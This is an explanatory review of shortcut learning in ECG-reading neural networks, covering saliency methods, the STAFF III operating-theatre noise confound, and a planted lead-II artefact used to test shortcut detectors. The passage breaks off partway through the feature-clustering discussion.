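# Shortcuts and confounders in deep-learning models that read electrocardiograms

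## How an ECG network can be right for the wrong reason

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors have used ECGs for more than a century to diagnose rhythm disorders and heart attacks. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks to do the same, sometimes on millions of recordings, and some of these networks detect conditions that no cardiologist can see in the tracing. But a network can also score well by using something other than signs of the disease, such as electrical noise in the room, a pacemaker, the make of the machine, the position of the electrodes, or the patient's age or sex. Machine-learning researchers call such a feature a shortcut. A network that depends on one may pass every test at the hospital that supplied its training data but fail at another hospital.

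### From electrodes to numbers

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes, one on each limb and six across the chest, to record twelve voltage traces called leads. Each lead measures a voltage difference between electrodes, along a different direction through the heart. Lead I is the left arm minus the right arm, lead II the left leg minus the right arm, and lead III the left leg minus the left arm. Three more limb leads (aVR, aVL and aVF) recombine the same three electrodes. The chest leads, V1 to V6, each compare one chest electrode with the average of those three limb electrodes, and the right leg serves as electrical ground. Because the leads share electrodes, the six limb leads contain only two independent signals, and a bad contact at the right arm disturbs every lead except III.

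The signal is weak, between 10 microvolts and 4 millivolts according to *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods*, so it picks up interference easily and the machine filters it. One filter removes slow baseline drift, below about 0.05 cycles per second (hertz, Hz). Another removes the fastest components; *Progress in Clinical Magnetocardiography* gives 150 Hz as the lowest cut-off that keeps errors in wave height small in adults. Many machines add a narrow "notch" filter at 50 or 60 Hz to remove interference from the mains. The machine also samples the voltage, usually 250 to 1,000 times a second. A ten-second recording of twelve leads at 500 Hz contains 60,000 numbers. These are the network's only input, and they carry traces of the filters as well as of the heart.

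Each heartbeat appears on an ECG as the same sequence of waves. The P wave is a small bump produced by the electrical activation of the upper chambers (the atria). The QRS complex is the sharp spike that follows as the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and its upward peak is the R wave. The T wave comes last, when the ventricles recover. The ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave, is normally almost flat, and a shift up or down there can mean that part of the heart muscle is short of blood.

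### Training on labelled recordings

Most ECG networks are convolutional (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, 2026), and they learn from the raw signal without anyone first measuring the waves. A convolutional layer consists of filters, each a short block of weights that slides along the recording. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the voltages underneath and adds the products, so the output is high wherever the waveform resembles the filter. In the smaller of the two networks in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2023), a first-layer filter covers five samples, about 50 milliseconds. The layer then sets negative outputs to zero and keeps only the largest value in each short stretch, and the next layer runs its own filters over the result. After several rounds, the final layers combine the results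 into a score for each diagnosis.

The weights start out random or nearly random. Training runs a labelled recording through the network, measures how far the score is from the label, computes how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the same procedure for photographs. The label may come from a cardiologist's reading of the tracing or from another test. In 2019, Attia and colleagues used labels from ultrasound scans of the heart to train a network on ECGs from over 44,000 patients. The network was trained to identify patients whose left ventricle pumps out 35% or less of its blood with each beat.

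Four measures recur in reports of these networks' performance. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the network flags. Specificity is the share of controls (recordings labelled as not having the condition) that it does not flag. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen control. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, which is the share of flagged recordings that are true cases.

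Attia's network reached an AUC of 0.93 on more than 52,000 further patients, with a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. Cardiologists cannot make this diagnosis from the tracing, which makes the result valuable but also means that nobody can confirm from a recording that the network relied on signs of the condition.

### Shortcuts and confounders

Training encourages a network to use any feature that predicts the label. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It did well on new pictures laid out the same way. When the team moved the shapes to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape. The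 usual test, on a randomly set-aside part of the data, could not have exposed this because those pictures had the same layout. Geirhos and colleagues also cite a real case, in which a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned to recognise hospitals, partly from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

ECG networks can also reach a right answer in a way their builders did not expect. Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, trained a network to estimate heart rate from a single averaged beat, which doesn't show the spacing between beats that heart rate is normally calculated from. The network was still off by only 1.6 beats per minute on average, compared with 8.6 for always guessing the mean. It probably relied on the T wave, which arrives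 sooner after the QRS complex when the heart beats faster, since blanking out the T wave worsened its estimates most. This is harmless, but a builder who saw only the error figure would have assumed that the network measured the spacing between beats.

A shortcut is a feature that the network uses and that predicts the label in the training data, but that is not the disease process of interest. A confounder is a factor linked to both the label and the recording, so it can become a shortcut. Suppose that an emergency department and an outpatient clinic use different makes of ECG machine. Most patients with heart attacks go to the emergency department, so the make predicts the label, and each make's filters leave a trace in the signal. The make is then a confounder, and it is also a shortcut if the network uses that trace to predict the label.

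The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders" as names for the same phenomenon. The distinction between confounders and shortcuts matters because researchers can find a confounder in a dataset before training a network, whereas a shortcut is a property of a particular trained network.

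It is hard to say whether a model that uses age is taking a shortcut. Age is not a disease, but it raises the risk of most heart disease, and a doctor would take it into account. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore count the influence of an attribute like age as a shortcut only where it does little for overall performance and makes performance less equal between groups. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to fix, but the result depends on how much improvement the user considers worthwhile.

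### Encoding, reliance and worse performance

Papers on shortcuts often fail to distinguish three findings that need different evidence: the network encodes a feature, it relies on the feature, and it performs worse when the feature is present.

If a feature can be recovered from a network's internal activations, the network encodes it. To test this, researchers freeze the trained network and replace its output layer with a new one, called a probe, which they train to predict the feature, such as the recording machine. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) applied this test to a network that identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. The probe could tell which scanner had made the image with an AUC of 0.914, although nobody had trained the network to distinguish scanners.

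A network must encode a feature to use it as a shortcut, but encoding it does not mean that the network uses it. The same study compared the weights that the network used to identify body parts with the weights that the probe used to identify scanners, and found them almost unrelated. When the researchers rigged the training data so that most images of each body part came from a single scanner, the two sets of weights began to align. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the change was not visible in the performance figures. This evidence is indirect, because similar weights are only a proxy for similar behaviour.

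Testing whether a network relies on a feature requires an intervention. The most direct method is to add the suspected feature to test recordings, or remove it, while keeping everything else the same, and check whether the predictions change. An "attacked" test set of this kind can show whether the network relies on the feature as inserted, provided the insertion is realistic and does not hide signs of the disease. Another method is to change the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label, retrain the network, and compare its predictions with the original's.

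Wagner and colleagues used a third method, testing with concept activation vectors, which examines activations inside the network. They gathered recordings with some property, such as a QRS complex wider than 120 milliseconds, and a random sample of recordings without it. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, which gave them a concept direction, the direction in activation space that represents the property. The classifier's accuracy measures how well the network encodes the property. They also computed whether a small push along the direction raises or lowers the score for a disease, which bears on whether the network relies on the property. They repeated this for ten directions in each of ten trained networks and kept only the consistent results. This is good evidence, though weaker than altering the recording itself, because a direction learned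 from examples also picks up whatever tends to accompany the property.

The third finding, worse performance, only requires comparing error rates between recordings with and without the feature. Shaulian and colleagues describe a European test of a network that detects weak pumping function. The network performed worse in patients with a fast heart rate, atrial fibrillation (a chaotic rhythm of the atria) or a wide QRS complex. This matters when using the network on such patients, but it doesn't show that the network relies on a shortcut. The feature might hide the signs of disease, be too rare in the training data, or accompany a form of the disease that is harder to detect. Relying on a shortcut can even make performance look better, because the network does well on recordings that contain the shortcut as long as it still predicts the label.

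Brown and colleagues separated the three by experiment. They added a second output to a chest X-ray network, trained it to predict age, and varied how strongly that training pushed the shared layers to keep or discard age information. This gave them 125 models that encoded age to different degrees. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), they deliberately skewed the data so that patients with the condition were about eleven years older. On these data, models that encoded more age information had more unequal error rates across ages, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.67. On balanced data the link disappeared. Models from the two datasets that encoded age about equally well, and so would have scored about the same on a probe for age, differed in fairness. Performance varied by 47% per decade of life in the skewed set and by 1.6% in the balanced one.

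Their last case was a network that classifies skin conditions, which they tested on acne. Acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than the rest, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed more acne in older people. Yet changing how much age it encoded had no systematic effect on this inequality, so they concluded that a shortcut was not the cause. That conclusion rests on a narrow margin. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.18 and just missed statistical significance, while 0.22 on the original effusion data had counted as a shortcut. The test also detects only reliance that makes performance unequal, so a network could rely on a feature in other ways and still pass.

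### How saliency maps are computed

ECG researchers who check for shortcuts at all usually use a saliency map, or heat map, which colours the recording to show which samples most influenced the output. Several attribution methods produce such maps.

The oldest of these saliency methods uses plain gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel and coloured the pixel by the size of that derivative. For an ECG, the map shows how sensitive the score is to a very small change in voltage at each sample. This method can miss an important input when the score has saturated, meaning that it no longer changes as the input changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then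 stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the map assigns the input zero importance, although the whole output is due to it.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the actual recording:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's score, $x$ the recording, $x_i$ one of its samples, $x'$ the baseline, and $\alpha$ the fraction of the path travelled, from 0 to 1. In the saturating example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is one half. Multiplying by the input's distance of 2 from the baseline gives the input its full attribution of 1. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the scores for the recording and the baseline.

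The baseline represents the absence of signal and should ideally have a score near zero. For photographs it is usually a black image. *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (Bender, Beinecke and colleagues, 2022) used a flat line at zero volts and approximated the integral in 64 steps. A flat line is not obviously neutral in cardiology, since a stopped heart produces one. With this baseline, the first factor in the formula is zero for any sample at exactly zero volts, so that sample always gets zero attribution. The map therefore cannot show whether a network depends on an ST segment being flat.

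Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), works at the last convolutional layer, where each filter has left a trace of how strongly it responded along the recording. Written for a signal in time, with $A^k_t$ the response of filter $k$ at position $t$, $y$ the score and $T$ the number of positions, it is

$$w_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_t}, \qquad L_t = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_t\Big)$$

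Each filter's weight is the average effect of its response on the score. The map $L$ is the weighted sum of the responses with negative values set to zero, so it doesn't show evidence against the diagnosis. The map is also coarse, because pooling shortens the signal before this layer and the result has to be stretched back to the length of the recording.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score and hands it down through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) required that the total stay the same from layer to layer, so that the values at the input add up to the score. In the basic rule, a neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each neuron $i$ below it a share proportional to what $i$ contributed:

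$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight between the two. When the denominator is close to zero the shares explode, so practical versions add a small stabilising term or treat positive and negative contributions separately. Many rules satisfy the conservation requirement, and they give different maps. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks which compute exactly the same function can also get different maps from this method.

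Occlusion, which needs no calculus, hides part of the input and measures how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In one picture, covering a dog's face changed the prediction from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball". Hicks and colleagues blanked out one wave at a time in ECGs. Removing the T wave raised their network's error in measuring T-wave height from 6 to 339 microvolts, while removing the P wave barely changed it. Occlusion is a real intervention, unlike the other methods, but a heartbeat with a piece missing resembles nothing in the training data, so some of the increase in error may come simply from the unfamiliar input.

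These methods often disagree about the same recording, and researchers have not settled which to trust. Wagner and colleagues trained networks to measure the height of one wave in one lead, so they knew which part of the recording should matter. Integrated gradients, relevance propagation and Grad-CAM emphasised the QRS complex even when the task was to measure the P or T wave. According to the paper's text, only plain gradients peaked in the right place in all six experiments, but according to a caption, all four methods emphasised the QRS complex. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) compared eleven methods and rated Grad-CAM best. Its measures included the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a map falls inside the region of interest. Such a measure is valid only if the network uses the region a cardiologist would use, and a network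 with a shortcut does not.

Even a faithful map shows only where the signal influenced the network, not which property of the signal did so. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a map that highlights a bird's head, which has a black eye and a red stripe. The map would look the same whether the network had used colour, shape or both. The ambiguity is worse on an ECG, because an artefact can lie on top of the waves. A highlighted ST segment is equally consistent with a network that reads the segment's height and one that reads electrical noise on top of it, as happened with recordings from an operating theatre. *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (2026) adds that the highlighted stretches often match no recognisable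 clinical feature.

Wagner and colleagues had this problem with left bundle branch block, a conduction delay whose main sign is a QRS complex at least 120 milliseconds wide. Their maps placed most of the influence on the R wave in lead V1 but did not show whether the networks used QRS width. The concept test on the same networks showed that they did.

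## Electrical noise in the operating theatre mistaken for a blocked artery

Brisk, Bond and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of confounding data features on a deep learning algorithm*, trained a network to recognise a blocked coronary artery about a minute after the blockage began. It did better than three cardiologists. The team then retrained the network with control recordings from a different room, and it did no better than guessing.

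### Arteries blocked on purpose

The coronary arteries feed the heart muscle. If one closes, the muscle beyond it runs short of blood (ischaemia) and starts to die, so doctors want to detect a blockage early. Researchers rarely have ECGs from the first minute of a blockage, because most patients reach hospital much later. The STAFF III database contains such ECGs, recorded from patients whose arteries doctors deliberately blocked.

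The 104 patients came to a hospital in Charleston, West Virginia, in 1995 and 1996 for planned balloon angioplasty, in which a doctor threads a catheter into a narrowed coronary artery and inflates a small balloon to widen it. The balloon blocks the artery while it is inflated. Charleston had switched from the usual series of brief inflations to a single long one. *The STAFF III Database* (Martínez, Pahlm and colleagues, 2017) reports an average of 4 minutes 23 seconds and a maximum of nearly ten minutes. Some patients needed up to five inflations, so the database contains 152 blockages, with start and end times marked by hand.

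Staff also recorded a five-minute baseline ECG from each patient, lying at rest, before any catheter went in. They did this in the patient's room on the ward, in the catheterisation laboratory where the procedure took place, or in both. Brisk and colleagues call the ward room the "restroom" and the laboratory the "theatre".

The original researchers wanted to study very fast components of the QRS complex, so they used custom-built amplifiers and, according to PhysioNet's *STAFF III Database* (2017), sampled the voltage 1,000 times a second in steps of 0.625 microvolts. A signal sampled at that rate can contain frequencies up to 500 Hz, so these recordings can include interference that a network can use but an ordinary hospital machine would filter out.

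### Two sets of controls

The network had to classify each ECG sample as occluded or not occluded. Brisk and colleagues took all the occluded samples after 60 seconds of balloon inflation. In the first version of the experiment, they took the controls from the ward room. The network reached an F1 score of 0.814, higher than any of the three cardiologists who did the same task. It also beat the STEMI criteria, the standard thresholds for how far the ST segment must rise before doctors diagnose an ST-elevation myocardial infarction. In the second version, the controls came from the theatre, before balloon inflation, and the F1 score fell to 0.533.

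The first score would not have looked suspicious in print. *Neural Networks for Ischaemia Detection* (2021), a review from Ulster University, where Brisk was a doctoral student, found an average F1 of 0.79 across the twelve studies that it judged good enough to combine. It had excluded 27 of the 45 studies it read in full because of concerns about their quality. (The comparison is loose, since only 23% of the people in those twelve studies had the condition, and a high F1 is harder to reach when cases are rare.)

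Some arithmetic shows how bad 0.533 is. Suppose that a share $p$ of the samples are occluded, and that a guesser who never looks at the ECG calls a share $q$ of them occluded. The guesser's precision is then $p$ and the sensitivity is $q$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

If half the samples are occluded, guessing by coin toss gives an F1 score of 0.5, and labelling every sample occluded gives 0.667. If the team used one sample for each of the 152 blockages and one control for each of the 104 patients, 59% of the samples are occluded, and the same two strategies give 0.54 and 0.75. Under either assumption, the second network scored about as well as a coin toss and worse than labelling every sample occluded.

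A change in class balance alone could lower F1 from 0.814 to 0.533, but it would have to be very large. A network that is right 81.4% of the time on both occluded and control samples has an F1 of 0.814 on balanced data. For its F1 to fall to 0.533 with the same accuracy on each class, the share of occluded samples would have to drop from a half to about an eighth.

### Why changing the controls exposes the shortcut

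In the first version, every occluded sample came from the theatre and every control from the ward. Anything that differed between the two rooms predicted the label perfectly, so the network could classify the samples without learning what a blocked artery looks like. In the second version, the blockages were the same but the controls also came from the theatre, so the room no longer predicted the label. A network that had relied on signs of ischaemia should have kept most of its performance.

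Brisk and colleagues call the problem data leakage, meaning that information about the label reaches the network by a route that will not exist when doctors use the network. Cross-validation, the usual safeguard on small datasets, could not have caught it. Researchers using this method divide the data into parts, train on most of them, test on the rest, and rotate until every part has served as the test set. De Jaegere (2021), in *Artificial intelligence for automated ECG analysis*, an editorial published alongside the study, explains that the team divided the data by patient in two ways, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, or 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Dividing by patient stops a network from scoring well by recognising individual patients, but it could not remove the effect of the rooms, because the link between room and label was the same in every part.

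The cardiologists scored lower because they were looking for ischaemia, which is hard to see after one minute, while the network could use the electrical noise, which was easier to detect.

Retraining on changed data in this way gives good evidence that the first network relied on the noise, but it compares two separately trained networks. A more direct test would run the first network, unchanged, on baseline recordings from the theatre. If it classified those healthy recordings as occluded, the second round of training could not explain the error.

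### Too little data, or too much noise?

The authors also attribute the collapse to the dataset being too small for the second network to learn anything useful. They tried transfer learning, in which training starts from a network that has already learned another task, but it did not help. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards broader application of deep learning methods to the automated analysis*, Brisk (2023) repeats that the network could not detect very early occlusion better than chance and that the earlier success "appeared to be due to data leakage".

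These two explanations are compatible. The first network learned from the same blockages in the same 104 patients. If that was too little data for the second network to learn the signs of ischaemia, it was probably too little for the first as well, and something else must explain its 0.814.

Blocking an artery does change the ECG in a consistent way, and the theatre's noise does not hide the change. Dumitrescu, Cobas Hernandez and colleagues (2026) analysed the same 152 blockages in *Multidimensional ST Injury-State Dynamics During Controlled Human Coronary Occlusion and Balloon Deflation*. They removed everything above 40 Hz, including mains hum. They measured the height of the ST segment in the six chest leads at seven moments after each R wave, and subtracted the patient's own baseline, using one recorded in theatre where it existed. During a typical blockage, a single pattern across leads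 and time accounted for 99% of the change. The total shift roughly halved after the balloon was deflated.

Their results also suggest why a network would have trouble learning from so few patients. Blocking the left anterior descending artery, which runs down the front of the heart, raised the ST segment in the chest leads within the first quarter of the inflation, or a little over a minute in a typical case. Blocking either of the other two main arteries mostly lowered it. A network therefore has to learn opposite patterns for the same label, and if it is given one sample at a time, it cannot subtract the patient's baseline as Dumitrescu and colleagues did. The ECGs of 35 patients also showed signs of an old heart attack.

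### What was different about the theatre

It is less certain that the shortcut was electrical noise. De Jaegere points out that Brisk and colleagues did not work out which variables were responsible. He blames background electrical activity in the theatre, such as that from fluoroscopy, the live X-ray imaging that guides the catheter. This is plausible, because a catheterisation laboratory is full of powered equipment and the STAFF III amplifiers would have recorded its interference.

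Recordings made in the ward and the theatre can differ in more than electrical noise. A patient about to have a heart procedure may be anxious or medicated, and either can alter the heart rate and the shape of the waves. The theatre recording is also made later, after the patient has been moved with the electrodes and cables attached or has had them reattached. Any of these differences could have helped the first network tell the groups apart. The experiment shows that the network relied on something that differed between the ward and the theatre, most likely electrical noise.

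The second set of controls did not remove every confounder either. Staff recorded all the baselines before inserting a catheter, so even in the second version only the occluded samples came from patients with a catheter in place. Some of those patients had also received injections of contrast dye, which can change the shape of the ECG, and Martínez and colleagues warn that staff left many injections unmarked. The second network could in principle have used these differences, but its score suggests that it did not. A network trained on more data might have, and its result with the theatre controls would then also have been misleadingly good.

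Researchers could settle the question about noise by comparing the frequencies present in the theatre and the ward, or by adding theatre noise to ward recordings and checking whether the first network's predictions flip. Another team later added a false signal to one lead so that it would know the right answer in advance.

### Reassurance from a saliency map

In *WaSP-ECG* (2022), a paper about a different training method, Brisk and colleagues mention that their group had earlier tried saliency mapping on a network for acute ischaemia. The maps appeared to show the network using the ST segment, as a cardiologist would. The group later discovered that it was not, and writes that the maps "provided false reassurance".

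This account probably describes the STAFF III network, which it fits closely, but the passage does not name the experiment and its citation leads to another group's paper. If the maps belong to this network, they may have highlighted the ST segment because interference stands out most where the heart's own signal is nearly flat. Changing the controls revealed that the network relied on interference, which the maps could not show.

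### Noise that has nothing to do with the label

The editorial confusingly says that electrical noise led to spurious results when the baseline ECG was recorded inside the theatre, but the spurious result was the one obtained with baselines recorded outside it. Read literally, the editorial's wording suggests that noise worsened the second network's performance by hiding signs of ischaemia, not that it inflated the first network's score.

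An experiment on other data makes the first of these claims look weak. Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, took 2,678 ECGs showing atrial fibrillation, a depressed ST segment or a normal heart. They filtered out the existing noise, then added real slow baseline wander, electrode movement, motion artefact, or all three together from an established collection. The heart's signal remained roughly three to ten times as powerful as the combined noise. They added noise in the same way whatever the diagnosis, so it could not become a shortcut.

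The team retrained only the final layer of a network that had already learned to classify photographs, so they had to turn one lead of each ECG into a picture. They used both attractor images, which capture the shape of the waves but discard the heart rate, and scalograms, which show the frequencies present at each moment. The F1 scores, averaged over the three diagnoses, were as follows.

| Training data | Test data | Attractor images | Scalograms |
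|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| All noise types | All noise types | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Clean | Baseline wander | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Clean | Electrode movement | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Clean | Motion artefact | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Clean | All noise types | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Noise seriously reduced performance only when the network had not been trained on it. When the training data were as noisy as the test data, performance fell by 0.05 or less. The second STAFF III network was trained and tested only on theatre recordings, so its training and test data were equally noisy. If noise had the same effect there, it would have lowered the network's performance by a few hundredths, far too little to explain a fall to chance.

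The comparison is limited because Venton and colleagues used noise from the patient's body and electrodes rather than from X-ray equipment, and had about 25 times as many patients. Their results also depended heavily on the choice of network, and some of the other networks they tried performed better with noise.

### Occlusion detection in 2026

Much larger datasets have since made the original goal realistic. *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* (Gustafsson, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used 540,372 ECGs from 225,824 patients who visited emergency departments in the Stockholm region. Of these recordings, 1,583 came from patients with a newly blocked artery, as labelled by the doctor who saw and probed the blockage during catheterisation. On patients held out of training, the model distinguished recordings with a blocked artery from all others with an AUC of at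 least 0.95. It detected 87% of the blockages at a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of the other recordings.

That threshold still produces mostly false alarms because blockages are rare. If 0.3% of recordings show a blockage, as in the full dataset, about one in twenty flagged recordings would be a true case.

The design avoids the fault in the first STAFF III experiment, because both cases and controls came through emergency departments. The recording machine or the hospital could still be a confounder, and the risk grows when researchers pool databases with different proportions of disease. Gustafsson and colleagues therefore recalculated the AUC separately for the most common ECG machine and all others, for the most common software version and the rest, and for the main hospital and the others in the region. Within a group recorded entirely on one type of machine, a model cannot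 use the machine type to tell cases from controls. Performance within that group should have dropped if machine type had been an important shortcut, but it stayed broadly similar. The model did perform better in patients who were younger, had no left bundle branch block, or had never been in hospital for heart disease.

This kind of check only works for confounders that somebody wrote down. The study accepted ECGs recorded within 24 hours of the visit, and some may date from after treatment had begun, perhaps in a different part of the hospital. A cardiologist on the team looked at patients whose ECGs from a single visit received very different scores. The high-scoring recordings showed a clear heart attack, while the low-scoring ones often had a much weaker pattern or a lot of technical noise. Noise seems to have made this model less likely to diagnose a heart attack, the opposite of what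 apparently happened in Charleston's recordings, but this evidence comes from selected cases and not a controlled test.

The model did less well in São Paulo, where its AUC was 0.83 on 401 emergency ECGs. Part of the drop may come from the Brazilian team's looser definition of a blocked artery, which included any culprit artery at least 95% obstructed. The make of the machine probably doesn't explain the drop. All the Swedish recordings were in GE's format and 71% of the Brazilian ones came from Mortara machines, but the results for the two makes were comparable.

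In São Paulo, the AUC was 0.96 for patients with a raised ST segment and 0.82 for those without. Doctors most need help with the second group, because the standard criteria miss these patients. A cardiologist is also least likely to notice in this group that the model is using the wrong feature. Gustafsson and colleagues say that because human oversight is difficult, such a model should be tested in randomised trials, with outcomes that matter to patients, before hospitals start to use it.

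## A false signal planted in one lead to test the detectors

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, planted a known shortcut by adding a false signal to some ECGs. This avoided the problem in Charleston, where nobody knew for certain which difference between the theatre and the ward the network had used. They trained a network on the ECGs, then tried three ways of finding the shortcut and four ways of removing it.

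The experiment follows Reveal2Revise, a procedure that Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues introduced in *Reveal to Revise* (2023). Researchers look for a suspicious feature, describe mathematically how the network represents it, change the network so that it stops using the feature, and retest the network. They repeat the cycle if they find another shortcut. The 2023 paper applied the procedure to skin photographs and hand X-rays, and the 2025 paper extended it to ECGs.

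### The planted signal

The ECGs came from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ten-second recordings that Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) describe in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*. Pahde and colleagues used 23 diagnostic labels, and a recording can have several. One label, which applies to 2,137 recordings, is left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the left ventricle's wall that often makes the QRS complex unusually tall.

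The team put a plateau, a constant high value, into the first second of lead II in half of the recordings with hypertrophy. They call this "static noise", a term that PTB-XL's own annotations use for electrical hum. They left all other recordings unchanged. In the training data, a plateau therefore always meant hypertrophy, but the network still had to learn genuine signs of the condition to recognise the half of cases without one.

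They trained an XResNet1d50, a deep convolutional network, on 80% of the recordings and kept 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. They then built an attacked test set by inserting the plateau into every test recording. The false positive rate for hypertrophy, meaning the share of recordings without it that the network wrongly diagnosed, rose from 0.00 (to two decimal places) on the clean test set to 0.43 on the attacked set.

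This is strong evidence that the network relied on the plateau. The plateau covers a tenth of one of the twelve leads, less than 1% of the recording, so it can hardly have hidden much of the heart's signal. The paper lacks a control in which a network trained on unaltered ECGs is run on the attacked set. High voltage is a sign of hypertrophy, so a plateau might lead even that network to diagnose hypertrophy. It is unlikely to do so in as many as 43% of recordings, but the control would have been easy to run.

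### Why accuracy barely moved

Accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.94 on the attacked set. Pahde and colleagues do not define accuracy, and they call the task "multi-class", which usually means one diagnosis per recording. But their numbers make sense only if the network gives 23 yes-or-no answers per recording and accuracy is the share of all those answers that are right. Wagner and colleagues had set up the same type of network this way, with a separate output for each of the 23 labels.

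About 90% of PTB-XL recordings do not have hypertrophy. If 43% of them become false positives, the network gives a new wrong answer on 39% of all recordings, but only on one label out of 23. The loss of accuracy is

$$\frac{0.43 \times 0.90}{23} \approx 0.017$$

which takes 0.96 to 0.94, as reported. If accuracy had counted a recording as right only when the whole diagnosis was right, it could not have been higher than 0.61 on the attacked set.

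Averaging over labels also makes the starting figure look better than it is. The average PTB-XL recording has 1.4 of the 23 labels, so a program that never assigned any label would score 0.94. The attacked network scored no higher than that, and the network on clean data scored only two points higher.

The result looks different without this averaging, as one of the image experiments in the same paper shows. The team stamped a false date and time on some pictures from inside the digestive tract and trained networks to sort the pictures into disease and no disease. When the team stamped every test picture, one network's false positive rate rose from 0.02 to 0.48, much as in the ECG experiment, but its accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.60.

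The attacked ECG network would be close to useless to a doctor diagnosing hypertrophy. Even if it detected every true case, only about one in five of the recordings it flagged would come from a patient with the condition.

### Clustering the recordings

The three searches all start from the same kind of table, with a row for each recording and a column for each learned feature. To build it, Pahde and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the hypertrophy score back to the last convolutional layer, where each filter responds to one feature. They then noted the highest relevance that each feature reached in each recording. They included only recordings labelled with hypertrophy, because otherwise the searches might simply have separated one diagnosis from another.

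Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) compares the rows. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced it to find the different strategies behind a network's answers. If $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the rows for two recordings, their similarity is

$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{\lVert r_i\rVert\,\lVert r_j\rVert}$$

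This equals 1 when the network used the same features in the same proportions for both examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the algorithm next links every pair of examples with a strength that depends on their similarity. The algorithm then looks for groups of examples that are strongly linked to each other and weakly linked to the rest.

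The original version compared heat maps of the input. It showed that an image classifier recognised horses partly by photographers' watermarks, but it worked only for artefacts that always appear in about the same place. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) removed that restriction by applying the method to relevance inside the network. They also plotted the results in two dimensions so that people could look for unusual groups.

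On the ECGs, SpRAy grouped the recordings with a plateau into a coherent cluster. But this cluster contained half of all the hypertrophy recordings, so it was not an outlier. Outlier searches rely on a shortcut affecting only a minority of recordings, which then lie apart from the rest. Someone who did not know about the plateau would have had no more reason to suspect one half than the other, and two genuine forms of the disease could have produced the same two groups.

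In the image experiments, the planted artefacts were in only 10% or 20% of one class, and SpRAy showed clear outlier clusters. This fits the explanation, but those experiments also used different artefacts and networks. A better test would vary the share of ECGs with a plateau and see at what share the cluster is no longer a clear outlier.

### Clustering the features

The team next compared the columns of the table, treating two features as similar if they were relevant in the same recordings. On a two-dimensional plot of these similarities, a small group of features, including 125 and 180, lay apart from the others. To find out what these features respond to, the researchers looked at the recordings in which they were most relevant. Those recordings showed the plateau in lead II.

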